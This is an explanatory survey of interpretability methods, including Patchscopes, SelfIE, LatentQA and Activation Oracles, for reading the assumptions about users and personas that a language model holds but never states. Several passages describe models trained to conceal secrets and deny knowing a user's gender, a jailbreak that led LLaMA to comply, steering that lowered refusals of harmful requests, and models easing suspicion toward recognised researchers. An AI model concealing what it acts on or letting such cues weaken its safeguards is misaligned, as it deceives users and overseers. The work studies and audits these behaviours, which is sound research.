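# Decoding hidden states to surface perspectives a language model never voices

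## What is a perspective that a language model represents but never voices?

An unvoiced perspective is information about a character, such as the writer of a text, that is present in a language model's internal activity but does not appear in the text the model generates. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it does this better if it has some estimate of who wrote the text, whom the writer was addressing and what the writer wanted. Researchers have found such estimates in the internal activity of a number of models, but much of this information never appears in the output. For example, a model's processing of a letter can depend on the writer's age and temper even when its reply mentions neither. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, now has several ways of putting this information into words.

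### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a program generates text by repeatedly running the model, drawing a token from the resulting distribution and adding it to the end of the sequence. During pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights until its predictions fit a vast collection of human writing. Post-training then turns the result into the assistant that people talk to.

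A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to predict the next token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes the standard design, the transformer. Each token starts as a list of numbers, typically several thousand. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, and after the top layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The running list is called the token's residual stream, and its value at a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Properties relevant to the model's processing tend to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so a state further along a direction represents the property more strongly.

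The model also passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. At every layer, it computes a key for each token, which works as an index entry, and a value, which holds the content, and stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and reads the values whose keys match. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links from earlier tokens to the prediction at token 101 of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each carrying 128 numbers. So whatever a model computed about a writer in the first line of a letter may be in the cache at that line, and a hidden state from the last line may hold only part of it. Replacing one hidden state also leaves the cache for all earlier tokens unchanged.

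A language model outputs only one token per pass, so much of what it represents during that pass can go unexpressed. In a case that Beckmann and Butlin cite, researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming line. The new line ended in "rabbit", and a direction representing "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line.

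### Why prediction rewards a guess about the author

Pre-training text carries no labels for what its authors believed. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model has reason to work this out anyway. The web as a whole is incoherent, because its writers disagree about nearly everything. A single document mostly comes from one writer, though, and mostly hangs together. Somebody who has just written that rutabagas are sentient will go on to make the other claims such a person would make, and a good prediction of the next sentence has to allow for that. In symbols, with *a* running over the possible kinds of author:

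P(next token | text) = Σₐ P(next token | *a*, text) × P(*a* | text)

The last factor is a guess about who is writing. A predictor with a poor guess there loses accuracy on everything that follows.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict them. A probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads one property from hidden states, then identified the author's type from the state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That is about the highest accuracy possible if A and B are equally large and share nothing, and each token is one proposition drawn at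 random. Under those assumptions, five propositions identify the author's type except when a believer in both sets draws all five from the same set, so a perfect classifier would be right 47 times in 48, or 98%. The hidden state would then have kept almost everything the text revealed about its author.

The second half of the experiment tested whether the hidden state could control the network's output. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it produced A-type articles 89% of the time. Andreas uses this result and earlier work on real models to argue that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations influence what the model writes much as the author's state of mind would have.

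The evidence from real text is patchier. Andreas reviews an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, with 92% accuracy. Setting the neuron's value high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. But sentiment is a very coarse trait of an author. In another study, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised a model's share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%. This shows a change in behaviour but doesn't establish what the hidden states contained. Andreas says that these are narrow slices of belief and intention, useful for particular tasks. The argument itself establishes an incentive, but experiments on a given network are needed to show whether it has responded to that incentive, and for which traits.

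Two broader accounts build on the same idea. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra. A chatbot keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather than committing to one character at the start. Similarly, if a chatbot "thinks of" an object in a game of twenty questions and its final answer is regenerated, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) adds an account of training. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, which are characters with fairly stable traits and views. Post-training then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses about the Assistant that would have predicted the response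 in that example and weakens the others. On this view, users talk to a character, and the network is more like the character's author. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. They also take seriously the possibility that another persona is playing the Assistant, or that there is an implicit author with a plot in mind that the Assistant knows nothing about.

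### A letter of complaint

Here is a constructed example. A heating company receives this letter:

> Dear Sirs, I refer to my letter of the 4th inst., to which I have had no reply. The boiler your fitter installed on 12 January has now lost pressure on four occasions. I enclose my log of the gauge readings, with corrections for temperature. I trust you will let me have your proposals within fourteen days. Yours faithfully, M. Hale

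The company uses a language model for its correspondence. The model generates a reply that expresses regret about the fault and states that the service team now has the log and an engineer will call within five working days.

Hale's age, job and attitude appear in neither letter. Most people would still guess that Hale is over sixty, an engineer or technician, and much angrier than the phrasing suggests. If the model has also formed a guess, that guess is its inferred author. It may be wrong, since a thirty-year-old clerk with an old-fashioned employer could write the same letter. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, make the same point about chat users in general. They aim to recover who the model takes the user to be, which the user's real attributes do not determine. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found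 directions in the residual streams of several open-weight chatbots that correspond to such implicit inferences. The inferences can go unmentioned even when they matter. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, report that two open models, OLMo and Gemma, sometimes left a user's age out of an answer that showed they had retained it.

An unvoiced perspective can also belong to a persona the model could have adopted but did not. The model replied to Hale as a polite service agent, but it could have answered as a company solicitor who admits nothing, or as the fitter, who remembers the job and blames the pipework. Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to claim that such simulacra are explicitly represented inside the model, although the simulator picture encourages that view. The "rabbit" case shows that a model can settle some of its coming text in advance,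 but the game of twenty questions suggests that it often settles less than one would think. The ability to speak as a persona may be stored in the weights, but the persona counts as an unvoiced perspective only if it is active in the hidden states while the model reads Hale's letter, and this has to be shown case by case.

The current persona can also hold views that it doesn't voice. The service agent might "suspect" that Hale invented the fourth breakdown, or that the whole letter is a test by the developers. These suspicions are the speaker's own attitudes, whereas Hale's fury is a fact about the inferred author. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an estimate of somebody's honesty is partly a description of them and partly the speaker's attitude. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that leading models can identify some authors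 from writing style alone. When the inferred user is a recognised AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report lower confidence about their own behaviour. Holmov and colleagues, discussing this result, note that the models rarely put the recognition into words.

### Encoded, decodable, used

Suppose somebody reports that the model "knows" Hale is over sixty. The report could be making any of three claims:

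1. The information is encoded. Hidden states differ systematically between letters from writers over sixty and letters from younger ones.
2. A method can decode it. Some particular probe or other reader, working on hidden states from letters it has not met before, gets the age right more often than chance.
3. The model used it. With the letter unchanged, a different age in the hidden states would have produced a different reply.

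A method can miss information that a model encodes. A well-known test case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares two published probes of this kind of network. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. That is worse than the 80% achieved by ignoring flips and assuming each disc still belongs to the player who placed it. A linear probe that used "mine, theirs or empty" instead was right 99% of the time, which shows that the network did encode the board, but not in the terms the first probe used.

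Something similar could easily happen with Hale. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using prompts that contain explicit cues to users' attributes. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict what the model itself believed about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. A probe trained on users who state their age may fail to detect it in a letter whose only clue is "inst."

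The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is wider, because decoding can be easy. A model computes its hidden states from the letter, so they cannot contain more information about Hale than the letter does. The letter contains plenty, and a successful probe may be picking up little besides its wording. Garg checked this for published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. A probe that outperformed the words-only classifier would be better evidence that the model had worked something out, but it would still not show that Hale's age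 affected a reply about a boiler.

To show that a model uses what it represents about a user, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Holmov and colleagues take the hidden state at the end of a conversation, compress its 4,096 numbers to 128, and write the result into a second copy of the same model that has never seen the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same multiple-choice answers about the user as the first. They can then push the compressed state towards, say, "female" or "low income". In Llama-3.1-8B this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, against 13% for a random push of the same size, but it also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. A more telling result is that refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62% when the researchers moved the model's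 estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign and kept the request the same. Moving its estimate of the user's gender affected refusals no more than a random push did.

So whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the output. The same model encodes an estimate of gender that a probe can read and an edit can change, but its refusals barely depend on that estimate. Similarly, M. Hale's age could have no effect on a reply about boiler pressure but matter a good deal in advice about a pension. Anything in the letter that shapes the reply has to pass through the hidden states, so it must be encoded there, though there may be no method that can find it.

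### The families of method

In all of the methods, the model under study is the target model, and the description or answer that comes out is a readout.

- Probes read one chosen property, such as an age band, from a hidden state by means of a simple classifier or a fixed direction.
- Patching into a description prompt, which the Patchscopes framework put into general form, copies a hidden state into a second prompt worded so that the model's continuation describes it.
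- Trained question-answerers are reader models, such as the decoder that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned to answer open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language.
- Open-ended describers put a hidden state into words without any question to guide them, as natural language autoencoders do, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scores such descriptions for what they claim about a text's author.
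- Direct questioning leaves the hidden states alone and asks the model, in words, who it thinks wrote the text.
- Persona transfer changes the character from inside, either by patching in hidden states from a run with a different persona or by steering, which adds a persona direction such as those in Anthropic's *persona vectors* to the hidden states during a run.

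## How can a hidden state be patched into a prompt that describes it?

When a researcher patches a hidden state into a description prompt, the model continues the prompt as if the state belonged to one of the prompt's own words. This requires no training, and the description can use any words the model can produce, whereas a probe can only output labels its builder chose in advance.

### The procedure

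Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, define the procedure by two sets of choices. One set picks out the hidden state: a source prompt S, a position i in that prompt, a layer ℓ and the target model M. The other set determines how to read it: a description prompt T, a position i* in that prompt, an insertion layer ℓ*, a reader model M* and an optional mapping function f, which adapts the state to the reader. (The paper itself uses "target" for this second set, so its "target model" is the reader.)

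1. Run M on S and save the hidden state at position i and layer ℓ.
2. Apply f to the saved state. If M and M* are the same model, f usually leaves the state unchanged.
3. Start running M* on T, which has a placeholder such as "x" at position i*.
4. When the run reaches layer ℓ*, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one: h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)).
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and draw the next token.
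6. Add that token to the end of T and repeat, keeping the replacement in place, until the description is long enough. The new text is the readout.

The second run has no access to the source prompt or its KV cache, so any information the readout gets from that prompt must come through the one patched state. But the reader's remaining layers can add other knowledge. If the state represents France and the readout is "Paris", the state may not have contained Paris. A correct readout shows only that the reader could derive the answer from the state, not that the answer was stored there.

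Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the hidden state of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The states from layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom". By layer 5, the output described a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. The model seems to combine the words into a representation of one person over the first few layers. A probe could have shown this only if its labels included "Wales" and "princess".

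### Why a model can read its own states

All of a model's layers share one residual stream, so states from different layers have much of their format in common. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), which presents a closely related method developed at the same time, suggests that this gives the model a unified representation across layers. That would explain why a state from one layer still makes sense at another. The model can already summarise a passage or continue a list, so the prompt only has to present the state as the passage or as the next item.

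The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a special case of this procedure. It uses the same model as target and reader, leaves the state unchanged and inserts it at the very last layer. No layers remain to process it, so the model converts it directly into probabilities for the next token:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state and W is the matrix that turns a top-layer state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The description prompt has no effect, because no later computation combines it with the state. The output is a ranking of single tokens. At the word "Yours" near the end of M. Hale's letter, a logit lens would probably show "faithfully" rising in the ranking from layer to layer, but no description of Hale's temper.

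Inserting the state at an earlier layer gives the reader model more layers in which to process it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that repeats random tokens ("tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂") to make the reader model name the token the state represented. From layer 10 upwards, in four models, this method predicted the next token the target model would output better than the logit lens did. It also outperformed the tuned lens, which fits a mapping to training examples.

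### SelfIE

SelfIE has the model summarize the hidden state as if it were a user's message. The prompt has a user turn with five copies of a placeholder, followed by the start of the assistant's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen, Vondrick and Mao overwrite all five placeholders with the same state, always at layer 3 regardless of where the state came from. The model then finishes the reply.

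They also score each word of the readout. A reader that has written "Mount Everest" may well add that it is a popular tourist attraction, even if the state contained nothing about tourism. The score for a word w is the difference that the inserted state makes to its probability, with the earlier words of the readout held the same:

score(w) = P(w | prompt, earlier words, inserted state) − P(w | prompt, earlier words)

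"Everest" should score high and "tourist" low.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao tested SelfIE on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with descriptions of a text-game world. The model reading the hidden state had to choose which of two conditions an object was in. It was right 60–80% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. A linear probe needed roughly 100 training examples to do as well. Smaller models did worse, largely because they failed to follow the prompt. The 7B model gave neither of the two options in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the 70B model. When the smaller models did choose one of the options, they were about as accurate as the 70B model.

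Some of their examples come close to showing what the model infers about a prompt's author. In one, they gave LLaMA a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's safety training, that contained a row of exclamation marks. Readouts from early layers mentioned urgency, and those from late layers described a user in crisis. LLaMA then complied with the harmful request. This single example doesn't establish that the supposed crisis caused the compliance.

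There is better evidence that SelfIE can locate states that affect a model's answers. Its developers instructed LLaMA to treat humans as more important than aliens, then used SelfIE's readouts to choose a state to edit and an equality-related state to replace it with. After they adjusted one layer's weights to make that change, the share of answers favouring humans fell from 100% to 2% across 100 new scenarios. With a randomly chosen state and replacement, it fell only to 95%.

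### What the description prompt lets through

The wording of the prompt limits what can come out. Three forms are common:

- **A list of examples.** Ghandeharioun and colleagues used "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", a similar entry for Samsung, and then "x". The reader continues with a short encyclopedia entry. This suits a researcher who doesn't know what to expect, but the examples still determine which sort of fact appears.
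- **An unfinished sentence.** "The largest city in x" asks for one attribute and leaves the vocabulary open.
- **A question or instruction.** "Tell me facts about X" is broad. A forced choice such as "The color of x is green or purple?" will usually get an answer whether or not the state contains one.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the readout. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026) took a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B from the end of a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and patched it into differently worded prompts. "The official currency of x" produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates, "The monetary unit of x" produced a peso, and a direct question produced the Dominican peso. None of the readouts mentioned New Zealand, perhaps because the phrase's last token held little information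 about the country.

### Reading M. Hale

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, represents the writer of the boiler letter.

The model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Dear Sirs" cannot reflect the log of gauge readings later in the letter. The last token of the signature is a natural place to take the state from, because the whole letter comes before it and models tend to collect information about a named person at the last token of the name. The last token before the reply is another candidate, but the state there may mostly encode plans for the service team's reply.

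A reasonable source layer to start with is somewhere around layers 10 to 16. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues extracted facts from GPT-J, an older open model, early and middle layers worked best. They think late states shift towards predicting the next token. After a signature, that token may just be a line break.

Inserting the hidden state at an early layer, such as layer 3 in SelfIE, is safer. With a late insertion, the lower layers have already processed the placeholder as the letter x, and later tokens can still attend to the result through the KV cache. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this problem placeholder contamination. Their readouts for "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna progressed from pasta to hotels to the socialite over the first six layers. For states from layer 7 onward, which were also inserted at layer 7 or later, the readouts described "x" as a placeholder or variable.

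A prompt that lists letter writers is better than the encyclopedia list, which would favour famous people called Hale: "J. Okafor: student, cheerful, asking a favour. P. Lind: nurse, worried, reporting a lost parcel. x:". The examples lead the model to give an occupation, a mood and a purpose, and they differ enough that none is an obvious default.

Here are three continuations the researcher might get, all invented:

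- *Informative:* "engineer, exacting and out of patience, demanding a repair". This is specific, and none of it comes from the examples. It should also change if the researcher substitutes a letter from a breezy customer who signs with the same name.
- *Empty:* "customer, polite, making an enquiry". This fits nearly everybody who writes to a heating company.
- *Misleading:* "astronomer, curious, reporting observations of the Sun". The reader has connected the surname with George Ellery Hale, the American astronomer, and ignored the rest of the state.

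The answer "astronomer" is at least easy to recognize as an error. "Engineer" could also be misleading if the reader guessed it from a trace of "boiler" in the state and the target model had formed no view of Hale's job. That readout would be identical to the informative one.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often word associations override a patched state in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They gave a model a phrase describing broccoli as purple, then patched the state for "broccoli" into a prompt that forced a choice between green and purple. The model could still answer "green". Across four models, readouts matched the stated colour about 19% less often for objects with a strong usual colour than for objects without one. Their dataset also covers the age, gender and culture that models associate with occupations and names, which is closer to Hale's case.

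Their remedy is to ask the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the patched state, which shows the reader model's default answers. They then subtract a multiple of those answers' scores from the patched scores. This improved results by up to 33% in relative terms. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead uses one step to propose descriptions and another to score each against the source state. The score ignores how likely the model was to write the description, so fluency alone doesn't raise it.

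### When the reader fails to read what is there

A readout can be empty even when the hidden state contains information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an inserted state can push the reader model's activations outside the range they had in training. The strength of the inserted vector also matters. *Superscopes* (2025) uses the mapping function to amplify the vector it inserts, partly to read the outputs of individual components inside a layer, which ordinary patching rarely manages to do.

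In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show how much an untrained reader can miss. They built a vector for each of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics by taking Llama's state after "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracting the average over topics. An untrained reader's description pointed to the right topic first only 1.3% of the time, even with six insertion strengths to choose from. Adding a mapping function trained on other topics, without changing the model itself, raised this to 93.7%, so the vectors almost always contained the topic.

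The gap between the untrained reader and a trained mapping depends on what the researcher inserts. Pepper and colleagues also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into more interpretable parts. They had a model write texts from each description and checked whether the texts activated the direction. The untrained reader scored 36%, and the best trained mapping scored 59%.

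### Counting a success at any layer

Many published accuracies for patching use a generous scoring rule. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every insertion layer and counted a case as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens from any of them. With this rule, patching significantly outperformed a trained probe on six of twelve tasks. For example, it found a company's chief executive 48% of the time, against 5% for the probe. But the probe had one attempt per case, could only give answers that appeared in its training data, and had fewer than 40 examples on half of the tasks.

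Li and colleagues applied the same rule to Llama-3.1-8B, giving each source state 32 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.95³² = 81% of the time. Attempts at neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the rule inflates accuracy by less than this. The table gives Li and colleagues' accuracies, in per cent, with and without the rule, including those for Ministral-8B, a reader from a different model family.

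| Fact to extract from Llama's state | Llama reads, any of 32 insertion layers | Llama reads, one insertion layer | Ministral reads, one insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 9 | 13 |
| Dish's country of origin | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 11 | 1 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 22 | 14 |
| Product's maker | 32 | 14 | 14 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 38 | 12 | 8 |

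The scoring rule doesn't account for the whole drop between the first two columns. The any-layer figures average over source layers 1 to 15, while the others use only layer 15 and insert at the reader's first layer, which may be a poor combination.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on invented people whose tastes bore no relation to their names. Patching then found the favourite sport of 24% of these people and the favourite board game of 27%. An ordinary Llama model given 32 attempts but no hidden states scored 19% on each, so most of the apparent success could come from repeated guessing among a small number of popular sports and games.

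The rule is also useless for finding out something new, because somebody must already know the right answer. A researcher with 32 descriptions of Hale wouldn't know which one to believe. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) has a grader choose the insertion strength whose output tokens are most coherent with one another. That works without an answer key, but a wrong description can also be coherent. A better method would be to choose the layers, strength and prompt using letters from known writers, then take one readout per new letter. Even then, the results may not be fully stable. When Li and colleagues ran their patching experiments one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38% to 49%.

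### Readers from another model

A more capable reader model might give better descriptions, but two models may not use the same direction for the same property, so the researcher has to fit a mapping function f on pairs of states from both models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for models within the same family. Reading Vicuna 7B's states with Vicuna 13B generally improved descriptions of people and places. Using the larger model was less useful in the Pythia family, where the smaller model was already the better reader.

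The evidence on reading across model families is weak. In the table, Ministral does better than Llama on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on three, and both score low on all six. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral reader on Llama's hidden states, it did far worse than the trained Llama reader, with 0% accuracy on currencies against 79%. They don't claim that reading across families is impossible, and they say their own training may have been inadequate.

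### Readouts of characters

Most of this evidence concerns currencies, sports and colours, and a character is harder to extract from one state. Ghandeharioun also studied user personas in *Who's Asking?* (2024). More recently, Li and colleagues published a few readouts of how an assistant was about to behave. In one case, the assistant was going to speak creatively, with metaphors from art and design. They patched a single Llama state into the question "How will the assistant express itself?" Llama's readout was that the assistant would use text-to-speech, natural language processing and machine learning. Ministral's was that it would be clear, concise and friendly. Both readouts are empty, as "customer, polite" would be for Hale, because they describe assistants in general. A Llama reader trained on such questions, with access to the states of all the tokens, got the creative style and the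 metaphors right.

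## Can a reader model be trained to answer questions about the character behind a hidden state?

A reader model can learn to answer questions about hidden states if it is trained on enough questions paired with the right answers. These answers are easy to look up for questions about a country's currency, but harder to obtain for questions about a character, because nobody has a list of the unstated assumptions a model has made about the people it deals with. Researchers can either give the target model a persona, so that they know the answer, or infer its assumptions from its replies.

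### Personas with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, gave the target model its personas. LatentQA is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states. Their training method resembles the way developers teach language models to answer questions about images, with hidden states in place of the picture:

1. A commercial language model writes a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that gives the assistant a persona or a goal. It also writes questions and answers about that persona.
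2. The target model processes a conversation under the system prompt, and the researchers save its hidden states.
3. A copy of the target model, which serves as the reader, receives these states in place of some placeholder tokens, followed by one of the questions.
4. Training adjusts the reader's weights to make the right answer more probable. The quantity it minimises is −log P(answer | hidden states, question).

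Some of the assistants in the dataset talk like pirates. In a training example of this kind (the wording here is invented), the system prompt could be "Act like a pirate" and the user could ask what to cook for dinner. The reader gets hidden states from this exchange and the question "How will the assistant speak?" The right answer is "Like a pirate, with plenty of nautical slang."

The choice of tokens that the states come from matters a great deal. Pan and colleagues take them from the system prompt, the user's message, or the user's message and the reply together. With states from the system prompt, the reader may simply recover the word "pirate". The question about dinner doesn't contain that word, but the model processed it after the system prompt, so its hidden states can contain information about the persona from the KV cache. A reader that identifies the pirate from those states has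 detected a persona before the assistant has written anything.

Training also prepares the reader model for inserted states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts this as an advantage over patching, but notes that the learned skill may not carry over well to new cases. M. Hale could be such a case, because nobody tells the heating company's model that Hale is angry.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a more general reader. The prompt for an Activation Oracle has the number of the layer that the states came from, one placeholder token ("?") per state, and a question in ordinary words. After the reader's second layer, the researchers add a saved state to the hidden state at each placeholder:

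h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's hidden state, v is the state from the target model, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 but keeps its direction. The same reader can therefore accept states from different layers, or the difference between two states, without recalibration. Pan and colleagues instead replaced the placeholder's state. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the placeholder states grew by a factor of about 100,000 during training.

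The training set has about one million examples of three kinds:

- **Persona questions.** These are 64,000 examples from Pan and colleagues' dataset.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** Seven existing datasets supply 336,000 examples, which ask, for instance, whether a review is positive, whether a statement is true or whether a text is about a man.
- **Missing text.** In 600,000 examples, the reader gets states from a stretch of a web page or chat and has to produce the words that came just before or just after it.

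The missing-text examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. They probably also make the reader less specialised. A reader trained only on persona questions can do fairly well by learning what answers to them usually look like. To reconstruct arbitrary text, a reader has to extract whatever the state contains, and the other two kinds of example then train it to turn that information into an answer.

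Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of mixing on twelve combinations of model and task. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of them and was within the margin of error in the other two. The larger amount of data could explain this, so they also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each for the open model Qwen3-8B. The set that devoted 60% of its examples to missing text did better on most tests than the set that had none, even though it contained fewer questions and answers. Increasing the total to a million examples improved results further. Mixing also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On one test, a reader trained on persona questions alone scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best, while the full mixture gave similar results at nearly all the rates they tried.

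### Models with something to hide

A reader trained on written personas might fail on a character that no prompt describes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model that can be used to test this, because each acts on information it does not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on states from the original models, then applied them to these altered copies.

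The first kind plays Taboo, a game in which one player gives hints about a word without saying it. There are 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, each with its own secret word, such as "moon". *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes their training. In the training conversations, the assistant gives hints and the user never guesses correctly, so the word never appears and the copy has to infer it. Karvonen and colleagues saved hidden states while a copy read a demand to name the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals) was based on the logit lens and scored 4%.

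A one-in-five success rate is low for practical use, but the oracle could have answered with any English noun. The score also depends on which states the oracle receives. A reader trained on persona questions alone scored 4% with states from the whole prompt and 22% with a single state from the start of the assistant's turn. An investigator who didn't already know the secret would have no direct way to tell which choice was better.

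In the Secret Side Constraint task, Llama-3.3-70B gets an ordinary request along with a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. The model follows both without revealing the second. The oracle recovered the hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best white-box method. This is weaker evidence than Taboo that the oracle can read information absent from the text, because the prompt contains the secret in encoded form.

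Of the three, the User Gender models come closest to having an unvoiced view of a person. They are trained on first-person questions with answers that suit a user of one gender. Nothing in the data states the gender, and the models also learn to deny knowing it. Since the advice looks ordinary, a reader of the transcripts could easily miss the assumption behind it. Karvonen and colleagues had the model process the question "What gender do you have on file for me?" and asked the oracle to choose between male and female. The oracle chose correctly 97% of the time, or 99.5% when it received only the last ten states.

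This is good evidence that a reader can detect a view of the user that the model acts on and denies, but the problem is easier than Hale's. Training put the same belief into the model for every user, so the oracle only has to detect which belief the model holds about users in general. A model that reads Hale's letter forms its estimate from one page of text, and the estimate may be weak or mixed. The oracle also had only two answers to choose from. When oracles for open models were asked open-ended questions about the tastes of invented people, they were right only about 14% of the time.

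The oracles matched or outperformed the best black-box methods, which use only what the model writes, on two of the three tasks but did worse on the third. The most effective black-box method was to begin a sentence such as "The secret is…" and let the model finish it. A model that conceals something when asked directly will often reveal it under a different prompt, without any need to read its hidden states.

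Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to look for changes in a model's character. They asked a model and its fine-tuned copy for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original's hidden states from the copy's, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. In one case, this identified a copy that had learned to give risky financial advice, although the prompt had nothing to do with money. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it typically found the subject of the fine-tuning but not that the advice was bad. An existing method that needed tuning for every case scored the same.

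### Reading a model's picture of its user

To train a reader on the model's view of its users, researchers need to know what that view is, and the users' real attributes don't settle it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, therefore use what they call revealed beliefs. If somebody asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, it has evidently assumed that the user is a woman. The researchers generate several replies, have a second model judge which value of the attribute each one assumes, and average its probabilities:

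p(a) = average over replies of P(judge answers *a* | reply)

Choi and colleagues' dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often the user exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt that reveals an attribute with a user message whose best answer depends on it. They kept a pair only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value and p(a) was higher than it had been without the system prompt. The second condition removes cases in which the model would have assumed that value anyway, as it tends to assume that users are from the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B, about one in five pairs passed (78,964 of 399,232).

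In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The reader model receives hidden states from the calorie question only. It has to answer that the model represents the user as someone who exercises a few times a month.

The most realistic test used PRISM, a set of real chatbot conversations with users who had also completed a survey about themselves. The Llama-3.1-8B reader identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The reader matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender more often, in 73% of cases, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. A reader that decodes the author a model has inferred should match the model's assumptions more closely than the facts, as this one did.

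However, revealed beliefs are an unreliable standard for subtle attributes. When asked for a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the character female. Choi and colleagues found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both produced the same gender. They found no usable requests for other attributes or for the 70B version of Llama. The 70B reader identified users' true genders 47% of the time, which is poor for a question that most people answer in one of two ways. Asking the 70B model directly gave the correct answer even less often, 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

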